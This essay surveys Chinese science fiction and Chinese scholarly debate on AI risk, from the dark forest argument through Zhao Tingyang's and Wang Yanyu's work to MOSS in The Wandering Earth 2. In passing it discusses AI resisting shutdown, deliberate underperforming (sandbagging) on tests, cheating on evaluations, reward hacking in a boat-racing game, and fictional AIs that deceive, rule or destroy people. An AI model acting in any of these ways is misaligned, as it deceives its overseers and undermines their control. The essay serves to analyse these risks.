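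It is hard to say how this affected dark themes, because critics have described the change without measuring it. Dark themes seem to have survived in print. The People's Daily celebrated the twentieth anniversary of the trilogy, which ends with the destruction of the solar system. Politically dark material faces limits that are older than the sponsorship. The Chinese edition of *The Three-Body Problem* puts its scenes of Cultural Revolution violence in the middle of the book, because the publisher thought them too risky for an opening. Ken Liu moved them back to the front in his English translation. Nummi (2022), in the master's thesis *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, suggests that the genre's resemblance to fable helps it escape the censors' attention. Møller-Olsen, in *Data Narrator*, calls the genre an unofficial forum for hopes and fears about the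 future.

An AI that takes over people's lives also seems to be acceptable. In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), as Nummi summarises it, China in 2066 has become a superpower by submitting to Amando, an AI that decides everyone's life in advance and makes people as happy as it can. Then aliens arrive and declare China a "land of promise", a phrase that is also a euphemism for a cemetery. *行歌三叠* by Wang Jinkang (王晋康), which has a similar theme, took first place among the novels at a science fiction competition in March 2026. In it, a superintelligence called Big Mama gives people a comfortable, perfect world in which they slowly lose their drive and sense of meaning. Peng Chao (彭超, 2026), in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗*, reads the novel as a warning about recommendation algorithms and automated decisions.

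The clearer effect is on how writers justify their work. In 2020 Chen Qiufan (陈楸帆), a novelist who also publishes as Stanley Chan, said that trying to make stories Chinese by adding Chinese symbols was laboured, though he hoped for "a truly Chinese order of science and technology". By 2025 Chen was vice-chair of the state-backed Writers Association's science fiction committee. Chen's *人工智能时代的科幻创作* (2025), an essay on writing science fiction in the age of AI, opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping and argues that writers must rebuild their "narrative sovereignty" (叙事主权) amid global competition in technology. Chen still wishes for a Chinese kind of future, but now expresses that wish in official vocabulary. The state's preferences probably affect films more than books, since every film needs a permit before a cinema can show it.

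### The dark forest argument

The argument comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel of the trilogy. Trisolaris, an alien civilisation, has sent a fleet to take over the Earth. Luo Ji, a sociologist, has learned two axioms of "cosmic sociology" from an older scientist, and the novel follows his attempt to work out what they imply.

1. Survival is the first need of any civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
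3. Trust cannot be verified. Suppose one civilisation is peaceful and believes that another is peaceful too. It still doesn't know whether the other believes this about it, or what the other thinks it thinks, and so on without end. Luo calls this a chain of suspicion. People on Earth can cut the chain by talking, because they belong to one species and live close together. Civilisations light years apart, with nothing in common biologically, cannot.
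4. Technology can leap. Humanity spent many thousands of years hunting and gathering, a few thousand farming, and only a few hundred in the industrial age. A primitive civilisation might therefore overtake an advanced one in the time it takes a message or a fleet to cross between them.

The second and fourth premises mean that no neighbour is safe to ignore, however weak it is today. The third means that nobody can settle the matter by negotiation. Luo concludes that the universe is like a dark forest where armed hunters stay silent and shoot any other hunter that shows itself. He tests this by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and somebody destroys it. Then he threatens to reveal where Trisolaris is, which would also reveal the Earth's position, and the invaders give up.

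One strength of the argument is that it doesn't need every civilisation to be hostile, since a few hunters who shoot are enough to make everyone else hide. It also depends on a premise that Luo does not list as an axiom, which is that shooting takes few resources and doesn't reveal the hunter's position. If strikes took a lot of resources or were easy to trace, many civilisations would do better to leave their neighbours alone.

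The trilogy is not about AI. It does contain clever computers, but they serve their makers. The most notable are the sophons, proton-sized computers that Trisolaris uses to spy on Earth and sabotage its physics research. Of the four premises, some apply better than others to people and AI.

Liu's axiom about survival applies fairly well to AI. Liu assumes that civilisations want to live, while Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. But unlike the Trisolarans, an AI has designers, who can try to make it accept being shut down. The axiom about scarcity applies less well. People and machines could compete for electricity and land, but Liu's axiom concerns matter in the universe and takes effect over enormous stretches of time, and two parties on one planet can trade in the meantime.

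By Luo's own reasoning, the chain of suspicion is weaker between people and AI than between civilizations around different stars. Language models learn from human writing and converse in human languages. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times, study its internal computations and retrain it, which civilizations in the dark forest can't do to one another. But people still can't be sure whether to trust a model, because it may notice that it is being tested and change its behavior, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Verification between people and AI is therefore possible in principle but unreliable in practice, while Liu's argument requires it to be hopeless.

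The premise about technological leaps fits AI best. It makes the same point as Jiang Xiaoyuan's tiger cub analogy, and an intelligence explosion would take years or months rather than the centuries Luo describes.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow. People cannot hide from machines that they built and that run in their own data centres. Neither side can attack without harming itself, because the machines need people to maintain the power supply and the chip factories, and people depend more and more on the machines. Unlike the hunters in the forest, people can also choose not to create the other side.

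The theory is a better fit for the people who build AI. When Lin Longnian said in Shanghai that the Americans and the British would carry on if China stopped, he was describing a chain of suspicion between countries. But Luo's exception applies to countries, because they share a planet and can talk, inspect and sign agreements. Liu's own premises therefore give them a reason to work on verification.

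### From obedient servants to artificial souls

China has a long history of stories about AI. Two scholars described it at a seminar on 17 November 2020, hosted by the Berggruen Institute's centre at Peking University and a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises what they said.

Wu Yan (吴岩), of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, begins his account before the economic reforms of the late 1970s. Writers then hardly distinguished computers, robots and AI, though the term "artificial intelligence" already appears in some of their stories. The machines in their fiction were educational and obedient servants. Some authors knew the theory behind such machines. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024) points out that Xiao Jianheng (萧建亨) mentioned cybernetics,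 the science of control and communication, in a 1960s story about a strange robot dog.

Wu saw 1978 to 1983 as the decisive years. By then Xiao was writing about algorithms and machine learning, and Wei Yahua (魏雅华) was writing about morality. In Wei's best-known story, from 1981, a man marries a robot that can only obey, becomes a tyrant, and loses his research papers when he drunkenly orders her to burn them. Readers began to ask what moral rules a machine should have. Later generations worried about AI that rebels or deliberately disguises itself, the possibility that troubled Jiang Xiaoyuan in 2015. Stories about AI have multiplied since 1984, and many of them are about competition between humans and a "post-human" species. Wu also thought scholars had neglected the stories written between 1984 and 2000.

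Sanfeng (三丰), a critic and researcher at the same university, saw writers over the previous ten years moving away from robots that follow logical rules, as in Wei's story, and towards machines whose minds grow out of neural networks. Writers wanted to know where a robot's soul or consciousness might come from. Sanfeng also urged them to concentrate on the near future, in which AI is everywhere and causes emotional and ethical problems for ordinary people. The British television series *Black Mirror* had been a very strong influence.

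The four novelists on the panel had different views on strong AI. Baoshu (宝树) thought nobody could rule it out, but that the current approach was unlikely to produce it because it imitated how people perceive and decide. Two years later ChatGPT showed how much a system could do by imitation. Fei Dao expected humans and AI to find coexistence and mutual trust extremely difficult if their values came to differ greatly. In his example, MOSS, the computer that runs the space station in *The Wandering Earth*, calculates that it is rational to abandon the people still trying to save the planet. He compared AI to a child and humans to its parents, who choose what to teach it. Xia Jia (夏笳) said that the first fictional robots, in Karel Čapek's 1920 play, reflected a need for factory labour, whereas strong AI reflects the wish for someone who listens and understands.

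### Trust at home

*Goodnight, Melancholy* (Xia Jia, 2017), published in Chinese in June 2015, alternates between two narratives. In one, the narrator, a depressed academic in the near future, lives alone with Nocko, a talking robot shaped like a baby seal, and Lindy, a silent stuffed rabbit with cameras behind her eyes. She takes Lindy out for sunlight, reads to her and slowly persuades her to speak. Lindy then recites things the narrator has told her about childhood, failure and fear. The narrator's therapist had advised her to treat the self she despised like a child and learn to love it, and Lindy turns out to be that child. At the end Lindy goes away, and the narrator hopes never to need her again.

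In the other narrative Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, spends his last years talking to a program called Christopher. Xia Jia invented the program, and she reveals that it relies on six tricks, such as repeating a speaker's last words as a question, or saying "That makes me sad" after anything negative. Turing confides in it anyway, and when he says that he loves it, it finally replies that it loves him too. Xia Jia ends by asking who wanted to hear that answer, Christopher or Alan. The question imitates a Winograd schema, a puzzle about what a pronoun refers to. AI researchers had proposed such puzzles as a better test of intelligence than the Turing test, and language models now solve them easily.

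One passage bears directly on the danger of AI. Turing tells Christopher about a world full of talking machines that look human, where the police want a mechanical judge that can identify every one of them by asking questions. Turing says this is impossible, because such a judge would know its own questions and could prepare lies to pass its own test. If a second judge changed the questions, the first could anticipate that too. The parable is a loose version of Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will ever stop, but it proves less, since an interview of a hundred questions is a finite task. Still, Xia Jia's postscript lists a paper on the logical limits of machine ethics and what they imply for autonomous weapons, and people who test AI models know the practical difficulty that a system capable of writing a test may also be capable of cheating on it.

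Liu Cixin and Xia Jia start from the same premise, that nobody can be certain about another mind. Luo Ji concludes that one should shoot first. Xia Jia's Turing tells Christopher that a person who wants to believe can talk to a machine as if it were human, while to a paranoid person every human will seem like a machine. The academic takes Lindy's hands and decides to trust her. Lindy is a rabbit stuffed with cotton, so the worst outcome is that the academic stays sad, but the same choice would be reckless with a system that ran a power grid.

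The story also deals with labour. A machine with a cartoon smile cleans the narrator's flat, and a worker wearing special gloves operates it from a distant service centre. Nummi takes a quiet park on a weekday afternoon as evidence that AI has not caused unemployment in this future. That may be right, but Xia Jia seems more interested in how the narrator never sees the people who look after her.

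### A robot that does as it is told

Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" (2014, in English 2017) is a fairy tale with a good deal of nonsense in it. An honest king leaves the throne to a son known as a compulsive liar. To rid himself of this reputation, the new king picks a robot soldier, built to be loyal to every king in turn, and orders it to become a greater liar than he is, without saying how. The robot wanders the world collecting lunatics' ravings, falls into a black hole full of secrets and climbs out again, and argues with Death, who offers it eternal peace. Before claiming to be unsurpassed at lying, it runs 256 verification routines and uses up nearly all its energy. It finally returns in the form of the king as a child. Tangent Online's review of *Clarkesworld #127, April 2017*, the issue with the English translation, describes the story as "exactly what the title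 says that it is".

Fei Dao has written about robots and stories more than once. *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao, 2025), from a 2013 collection, begins with a king who cares only for stories and exiles every storyteller who runs out of them.

Nummi finds in both Xia Jia and Fei Dao an AI that learns by itself, outperforms people at certain tasks and remains loyal to them, and suggests that this reflects a Chinese view of AI. Two stories are too few to support that, as Nummi partly concedes. The loyalty of Fei Dao's robot is also not very reassuring, since, as Nummi notes, it will pursue its mission by any means, however unreasonable the request. This is close to Bostrom's fear of a capable machine with a badly chosen goal, though Fei Dao treats it as comedy and the robot does little harm beyond annoying some men in a bar.

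### Work, copies and comfortable rule

In Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" the city folds and unfolds so that three classes can take turns on the same ground. Five million rich people have a full 24 hours, and 50 million workers get eight hours of the night. At a banquet a man offers a senior official a technology that would process the city's waste automatically. The official turns it down because the waste workers would lose their jobs. Kai-Fu Lee and Jiang Xiaoyuan argued about the same threat of unemployment in 2017, but in the story the state prevents unrest by keeping the workers busy and out of sight.

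Hao's collection *人之彼岸* (2017), roughly "the far shore of the human", deals with AI throughout. In "Where Are You", a busy entrepreneur sends an AI double to talk to his girlfriend. In "The Question of Love", an AI housekeeper is suspected of attacking its inventor, and the case shows how little the family members understand one another. In the gentler "Qiankun and Alex", programmers tell an AI that manages much of the world to learn from a small boy, whose pointless games the AI cannot explain.

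"The Island of Humans" comes closest to depicting a catastrophe. Astronauts return after more than a century to an Earth where an AI called Zeus guides people through brain implants. Most people are content, and the astronauts have to decide whether to resist. Humanity survives, but people have lost the ability to direct their own lives, as they have under Han Song's Amando and Wang Jinkang's Big Mama. Losing control is pleasant in these books, and most of the people who have lost it would not say they had. This resembles the philosophical worry Liu Liyuan described in 2015 about people who leave every decision to computers.

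### Destroyers and solutions

The 2020 anthology *Artificial Gods* was the period's most explicit attempt to collect Chinese worries about AI. According to SHINE's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, its 14 stories, by 12 writers, are all about relations between people and AI, which may be "a powerful destroyer or an innocent creature". The editor, Liu Weijia (刘维佳), said that many people had thought it groundless to worry about the threat of AI until AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and that science fiction writers had been thinking about it for much longer. Liu Cixin recommended the book.

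One of the stories is "The Gate of the Machines" by Jiang Bo (江波). Zhang (2026), in *From fiction to reality*, describes it as a dark vision of humans and machines merging until the line between them blurs. Zhang contrasts it with *Living With Robots*, a collection that won the Chinese Nebula Award in 2023, whose hero, a clumsy and endearing robot named LW31, is more like a roommate than a conqueror. Zhang also dates Jiang Bo's story to about 2023, but the anthology had published it three years earlier. The danger in the story is that people lose their identity as humans, which was also Jiang Xiaoyuan's objection to merging with machines.

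*AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, pairs each of ten stories by Chen with an essay by Lee. The stories illustrate technologies that Lee expected within 20 years, and the essays explain them. The subjects include insurance, deepfakes, teaching, self-driving cars and jobs. In "The Job Savior", a company that finds new work for people replaced by machines faces a rival whose attractive new jobs turn out to be simulated.

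Only "Quantum Genocide" approaches the end of the world. A scientist who has lost his family in a wildfire turns to terrorism and sends out swarms of autonomous drones, which kill as he intends. Lee argues in his essay that deterrence, which has restrained the use of nuclear weapons, may fail with such drones because nobody may be able to trace an attack. Liu's theory fits AI most closely here, rather than in any story of rebellious robots, because shooting in the dark forest is also attractive when it can't be traced.

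Blood Knife's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a hostile review, objects that the book presents technology as a route to a society of plenty, treats a basic income as inevitable, and dismisses a new caste system as a worst case for countries that fall behind. The book's optimism is unsurprising, since its co-author invests in AI. Chen's stories can be less cheerful. Reviewing the earlier collection *人生算法* ("Algorithms for Life") in *人工智能时代的科学反思与灵魂拯救*, Zhao Yao (赵耀) finds Chen less interested in dramatising the threat from AI than in asking where people should go under its influence.

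In a later interview with the International Science Council's Centre for Science Futures, Chen compared technology to a virus that evolves with its human host and may have a purpose of its own. Chen also doubted that anyone could align AI with a single standard of human values, because people in different countries and cultures have never agreed on one. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to share human values in full, but it matters less for avoiding human extinction, which hardly any culture favours.

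### How rare is extinction?

No survey has counted Chinese stories by the kind of danger that AI poses in them, so any estimate of how common each kind is rests on small samples that critics chose for other reasons. At the Berggruen seminar, Sanfeng named eight recent Chinese stories. Four, by Xia Jia, Hao, Chen and Mu Ming (慕明), trace the origins of a robot's soul or consciousness. The other four, by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen and Hao, are about how AI affects ordinary lives in the near future. Neither group is about extinction. MOSS came up only because Fei Dao mentioned the film. But Sanfeng was openly recommending stories about the near future, and would naturally have picked few about human extinction. At least one of the 14 stories in *Artificial Gods* features an AI as destroyer, and one of the ten in *AI 2041* involves mass killing.

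These handfuls are small next to the total number of stories published. Li Ke (李珂, 2023), in *2022年度中国短篇科幻小说创作综述*, counts nearly 400 short science fiction stories in 2022 alone. Li identifies worldly life, disaster and Chinese elements as the main themes, and lists the ethics of humans and machines as one topic among others. Liu Yujie (刘玉杰, 2023), in *2022年度中国中篇科幻小说创作综述*, counts about 70 novellas for the same year. Li's figures come from an open database of Chinese science fiction, so somebody could use it to count the stories about intelligent machines.

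Critics who read widely agree on the direction of change. Zhan Ling (2026) finds in *当代中国科幻小说的青春叙事及其诗学精神流变* that, in stories about growing up, the relation between people and technology has shifted since the start of the century from conflict to coexistence. Bao Yuanfu and Chen Tianlan sort the robots of online fiction into five types in *中国网络科幻小说的机器人叙事与伦理构建*, but their summary does not include how common each type is. Online novels have a very large readership, and if killer machines are common anywhere in Chinese fiction, they may well be common there.

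Novelists were slow to take up the subject. Peng Chao's review of the novels of 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, described AI as a new area of growth, with works of a substance rarely seen in recent years (*2023年度中文长篇科幻小说创作综述*, 2024).

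## 2018 to 2022: Scientists and philosophers dispute whether strong AI should be built

Chinese novelists spent much of this period asking how a robot might acquire a soul. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua (周志华), a computer scientist at Nanjing University and a leading expert on machine learning, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that colleagues should not make such a machine. Philosophers, historians of science and other computer scientists took up the question over the next four years, mostly in academic journals, and few of them agreed with Zhou.

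### Zhou Zhihua's advice to researchers

Brian Tse, who later founded the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, translated the central passage into English for a conference on advanced AI. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) quotes Zhou as writing that the day strong AI emerges will probably be when "humanity faces the greatest survival crisis". Zhou concludes that serious researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results "should not touch strong AI".

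Zhou gave his reasons again in a panel discussion that the journal editor Zhao Weijie (2022) published as *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He said that computer scientists want to make intelligent tools that obey and help people. A self-conscious machine might disobey, or even replace humans on the planet, so making one would defeat that purpose. Together, the two statements imply that researchers have little reason to attempt strong AI if they expect to fail, and a strong reason not to if they expect to succeed.

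Zhou's remedy is for each researcher to abstain, and the profession would give up very little by doing so. He used strong AI in the stricter Chinese sense, which includes consciousness, and hardly any computer scientist was trying to make a conscious machine. His favourite analogy, which he gave the panel, was that aircraft fly without imitating birds. By the same reasoning, a machine might outthink people without being conscious, and Zhou's advice would not stop anyone from building it. Chatbots gained a good deal of general ability through ordinary work on better language tools, without their developers ever breaking Zhou's rule. Appealing to individual consciences also doesn't answer Lin Longnian's point, made in Shanghai in 2017, that researchers abroad would carry on regardless.

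### Zhao Tingyang's near and distant worries

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on AI in the same year. It divides worries about AI into near (近忧) and distant (远虑), terms from Confucius's saying that people who don't think far ahead will soon have trouble close at hand. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated the essay for an English newsletter on Chinese AI. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* lists four near worries. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The others are unemployment (Zhao thinks Marx failed to predict high technology), people's growing estrangement from one another, and AI weapons.

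Zhao's distant worry is superintelligence, which in his words, as Tse translates them, may cause "the irreversible end of humanity, and at least the end of human history". He developed the argument in a 2022 book, which Zhou Xuejian reviews chapter by chapter in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhao claims that present AI is only a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows rules step by step. It lacks subjectivity and cannot deal with infinity or with questions about itself. A "super Turing machine" with subjectivity and free will could reflect on its own rules and change them to suit its needs. If it also invented a universal language of its own, as powerful as human natural language, it could use that language to reinterpret and redefine every other program, and it would no longer have to follow any rule people had written.

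Zhao's machine is more interesting than the Terminator that Liu Liyuan described in 2015 because it could be dangerous without hating anyone, as long as it could revise its rules. This part of the argument doesn't require free will, which nobody knows how to test for, but Zhao links free will to the ability to revise rules. Zhou Xuejian reads him as saying that the danger lies in AI's potential for self-consciousness, not in what it can do now. Bostrom, to whom Ding's title compares Zhao, doesn't need to assume that AI could have free will or self-consciousness.

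Zhao proposed several remedies. He wanted almost unlimited energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence would not need to compete for it. This answers Liu Cixin's axiom about scarcity for energy, but land and minerals would still be limited. He also wanted engineers to build a kind of self-destruction bomb into an AI system that would go off if the system tried to modify its own programming. This would be hard to do because developers change their models every time they retrain them, so the bomb would have to tell permitted changes from forbidden ones. It also would not go off if a model wrote the code for its successor without changing its own.

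His political remedy is the most ambitious. Zhao is best known for reviving *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", an ancient Chinese idea of a political order that includes the whole world. He thinks only such a system could control capital and power well enough to manage technological risk, and that it should use global authority to limit any high-risk behaviour. This addresses Lin's objection, since under a world authority there would be no rival country to carry on. But it makes safety depend on a change in world politics that is probably further off than the technology. Treaties and inspections between rival states would be more modest.

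### The case that AI is a tool

Liu Feng (刘锋), who studies the internet as a kind of brain, thought such worries groundless. SELF (2018), a Chinese popular science forum, published an exchange in which an audience member asked him whether the internet might become conscious once it had enough connections. Liu replied that European scientists had connected many simulated neurons without producing consciousness, and that basic questions about how it arises remained unsolved. He said that there was no scientific path to a conscious machine, and that some people were behaving like the man of Qi in the old fable, who feared that the sky would fall. This is a fair reply to Zhou Zhihua and Zhao, who both made consciousness part of the danger, but it does not address Bostrom's argument.

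Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan University, argued in *阐释的偏差* that science fiction films mislead the public about AI. Xu granted that the films had made AI famous and so indirectly helped it win commercial and official support. But drama favours robots that look human and have powers current AI lacks, and Xu argued that viewers apply these images to real AI, which causes needless hope as well as needless panic. This criticism fits Jiang Xiaoyuan, who drew his examples from Hollywood. It has less force against arguments like Zhao's, which rest on premises about computation and do not depend on films.

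Yuan Wei (袁伟, 2021) argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, a Marxist essay on whether AI will rule people or serve them, that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it. That use depends on the mode of production, so what matters is who owns the machines and for what purpose. This explains unemployment or surveillance much better than talk of rebellion does. However, the argument depends on someone always being able to decide how AI is used, which people who fear a loss of control doubt.

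Han Shuifa (韩水法), a philosopher at Peking University, accepted more of the danger but remained optimistic. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Han (2019) acknowledged that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. He thought popular opinion contradicted itself by denying that human nature must change while despairing at what AI might become. Han argued that people improve their own intellect as they invent and upgrade machines, and that from now on they will have to promote their own evolution deliberately, including by gene editing. His argument gives reason for hope only if people can change about as fast as their machines, and Hawking had said in Beijing in 2017 that slow biological evolution would hold people back.

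### Wang Yanyu on why ethics codes fail

Wang Yanyu (王彦雨), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, presents a concern about strong AI that does not depend on machine consciousness. In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang (2020) uses "strong AI 1" for a machine that becomes conscious and decides to control people. Wang considers this more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, citing the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming (蒲慕明) on how little brain scientists yet know about how consciousness arises. Wang instead fears "strong AI 2", a system that can change its goals or form new ones by itself and then act on them.

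Wang suggests seven ways such a system might come about, including AI systems that learn from one another, systems that improve their own code, and weapons that move from partial to full autonomy. The examples are weaker than the definition. Wang describes Google's AutoML as inventing new AI systems entirely free of human control, but it searched among designs that engineers had defined for it. The robot Promobot's two attempts to escape from its laboratory within a week in 2016 may have been partly staged by its maker for publicity. A better example, from Wang's list of present-day failures, is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it went round in circles to collect points, catching fire and hitting other boats. The program followed the badly specified goal its designers had given it rather than forming a new one, so trouble can start well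 before "strong AI 2".

Most of the paper is about why existing controls would not work. Wang argues that ethics codes fail because they state what people ought to do but carry no penalty. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at United Nations talks in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on a ban, and the meeting ended with non-binding recommendations. Companies also fail to restrain themselves when there is money to be made. Google's staff forced it out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, but Amazon and Microsoft went on seeking military customers. Terrorists can copy software far more easily than they can obtain nuclear material.

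The remaining obstacle was the belief that science has no forbidden zones, and Wang's evidence on this point counts directly against Zhou Zhihua's remedy. Joseph Redmon, who invented a widely used method for recognising objects in images, gave up computer vision because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. A former robotics researcher at Google replied that scientists shouldn't stop their work because it might do harm, and Wang thought that most would agree. Zhou believed that AI researchers wanted only tools, but Wang believed that they were always trying to make systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves. He concluded that "strong AI 2" was highly likely, given enough time.

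Wang drew heavily on Liu Yidong (刘益东), who had written about "knowledge that causes destruction" (致毁知识) since 1999. Liu argued that AI could threaten human safety by producing such knowledge even before it surpassed human intelligence. He also argued that societies handle dangerous technology badly because competitors trapped in a prisoner's dilemma keep making big mistakes, and because fast-moving projects are hard to turn back. He added that a technology's benefits do not cancel its harms, and that powerful tools, like the magic ring in Tolkien's novels, let ordinary people or robots make mistakes that only great powers could make before.

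Wang proposed a new field, "AI riskology" (人工智能风险学), separate from AI ethics. Its members would start by asking what harm a technology could do, then draw red lines for research, track accidents and publish forecasts of future dangers. The state would enforce the red lines by withdrawing funds, imposing fines or prosecuting. Wang did not insist on worldwide consent and thought an agreement between two or three companies would be worth having if they could put it into practice. The programme is practical but has the same gap as Zhou's advice, since a national red line binds only one country's researchers.

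In a 2020 article, Chen Xiaoping (陈小平), a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, proposed a narrower plan, in which industry would apply AI in closed settings where engineers can define in advance the situations a system will meet. Such a system is unlikely to behave unexpectedly. Chen's list of risks, which Wang reproduces, nevertheless includes both applications and the technology itself getting out of control, and he wanted scientists to predict dangers and ban particular technologies where necessary. His plan suits warehouse robots, but it no longer described the main use of AI once companies released chatbots meant to answer any question from anyone.

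In a 2022 speech translated by Logogram, Zhang Bo (张钹), a founder of AI research in China, said that people had expected to lose control only when robots came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang meant that engineers cannot reliably predict or explain what neural networks do. His main example of harm was fraud with deepfakes, and he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He was chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

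### The Beijing AI Principles

Wang counted more than 70 sets of AI ethics rules worldwide. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-supported laboratory, published one of them, the Beijing AI Principles, in May 2019 with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Zeng Yi (曾毅), who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting.

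Most of the 15 principles concern issues such as privacy, fairness and education. The one on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and recommends strategic designs to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature in the future". Another calls for cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race". Neither calls on anyone to refrain from building anything, and neither carries a penalty, so Wang's objection applies in full, as it does to the state's 2021 ethical norms. But the principles did include superintelligence, which Liu Feng had treated as a fable, in a document backed by the country's leading universities.

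Zeng's interest in the subject predates 2019. Tse quotes the aims of one of Zeng's courses, which include preparing students to "prevent existential and potential risks", and an earlier set of Harmonious AI Principles that required designers to protect people, and AI systems themselves, from known and possible dangers. Company founders used similar language. Pony Ma of Tencent said in a set of principles that any general or superhuman AI should serve the interests of humanity, and Robin Li of Baidu ranked "safe and controllable" first among his own principles.

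In a 2021 paper on strong AI, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues proposed assessing such a system by its capability, motivation and behaviour. As countermeasures, they recommended making models interpretable, strictly limiting an AI's basic values and giving it human ones. But they gave no consistent account of how to instil human values. As Logogram points out, they first described evolutionary algorithms, which breed better programs by selection, as a feasible method, then called this extremely difficult and said that only copying a whole brain would work.

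### A survey of 1,032 people

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report a survey of other people's views that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. They defined strong AI as AI at or above the human level in every respect, and did not mention consciousness. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, 29 per cent worked in AI as scholars or developers, 27 per cent in other natural sciences and 5 per cent in the humanities and social sciences, while the rest had other jobs. Sixty-three held honours from the main Chinese AI and computing societies or the Beijing academy.

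About 77 per cent of respondents said that strong AI should be developed, and 68 per cent said that it poses an existential risk to humanity. Assuming roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent gave both answers. Among the honoured experts the figures were 79 and 72 per cent, but the group was too small for a four-point difference to be meaningful. People outside the AI field were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk. Humanities scholars were the least supportive of building strong AI, though 64 per cent of them were still in favour.

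Respondents' most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Only about 5 per cent of the honoured experts thought that by 2030 an AI could adapt to its surroundings as well as a person, and they most often named the fruit fly as the limit of what it could match. According to Tse, Chinese researchers in an international survey five years earlier had given a median estimate of 28 years until human-level AI, or about 2044. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the later dates don't prove that opinion had become more cautious.

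The researchers shared the questionnaire through WeChat and friends, so the respondents do not represent Chinese scientists in general, let alone the public. The word "risk" is also vague, since someone could answer yes whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. Even so, two thirds of the respondents accepted that the danger existed before ChatGPT was released, but they did not draw Zhou Zhihua's conclusion from it. Neither did Zeng and Sun, who wrote that preventing strong AI would go against the majority and recommended early research on the risks.

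### Who changed position

Zhou Zhihua's view changed little between 2018 and 2022, and Zhao Tingyang's book kept the self-destruct mechanism and the *tianxia* system. Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛), an expert on computer vision, changed his position. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018) is the English version of a lecture on AI that he gave to the standing committee of China's legislature in 2018. In Tse's translations, Tan wanted AI to be "secure, controllable, and reliable" and called the leap from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend". On the 2022 panel he welcomed systems that could do several tasks, but said that an AI with all of human intelligence was "neither possible nor necessary" and shouldn't be a major direction of research.

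The psychologist Fu Xiaolan (傅小兰) disagreed with Tan and Zhou, arguing that a machine meant to live among people as a counterpart would seem to need self-consciousness. The panel's chair, Lin Huimin (林惠民), went further than Tan and said that computers cannot extend their own abilities, since only people can design and write programs, but ChatGPT could write programs when it was released seven months later.

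Huang Tiejun's views changed more. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that nobody could tell whether it would bring "angels or devils". By 2021 he was writing about defences against it. Zeng had always taken the danger seriously but came to think it was much closer. When he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause on the largest models, he told Shen (2023), a reporter at Wenhui Bao, that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that six months would not be long enough to prepare.

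## Since 2023: The Wandering Earth 2 and Liu Cixin's case for AI as humanity's successor

*The Wandering Earth 2* opened in Chinese cinemas on 22 January 2023, the first day of the lunar new year and two months before Zeng Yi signed the pause letter. The film is about a computer that intends to destroy humanity in order to preserve human civilisation. It took about 615 million dollars. Liu Cixin, who wrote the story behind the series, was one of the film's producers. In interviews since then, Liu at first played down the idea that AI will rule people, but later suggested that the Earth's future may belong to AI and still be worth having.

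### MOSS and its namesakes

In the film, the Sun will engulf the Earth within a century, and a United Earth Government builds 10,000 giant engines to push the planet out of the solar system. It shuts down a competing project to upload people's minds into computers. Tu Hengyu, an engineer who worked on both projects, has saved a two-minute sample of his dead daughter's consciousness. He tries to load it into the 550W, the newest of the quantum computers that serve the engine programme. The engines on the Moon then explode, and the Moon starts to fall towards the Earth.

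Only a scene during the credits reveals the computer's part in all this. The 550W now calls itself MOSS, which is what "550W" looks like upside down. It tells a digital copy of Tu that it was involved in every major crisis in the story, including some still to come. Peliplat's *Rating C+*, a viewer's review, quotes its explanation: "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." MOSS leaves open the possibility that digital people could live on under its rule. It shows no hatred of anyone. Like almost everybody in the film, MOSS wants human civilisation to continue, but it treats living people as the obstacle. This is another example of Bostrom's badly chosen goal, and it does far more damage than Fei Dao's lying robot did.

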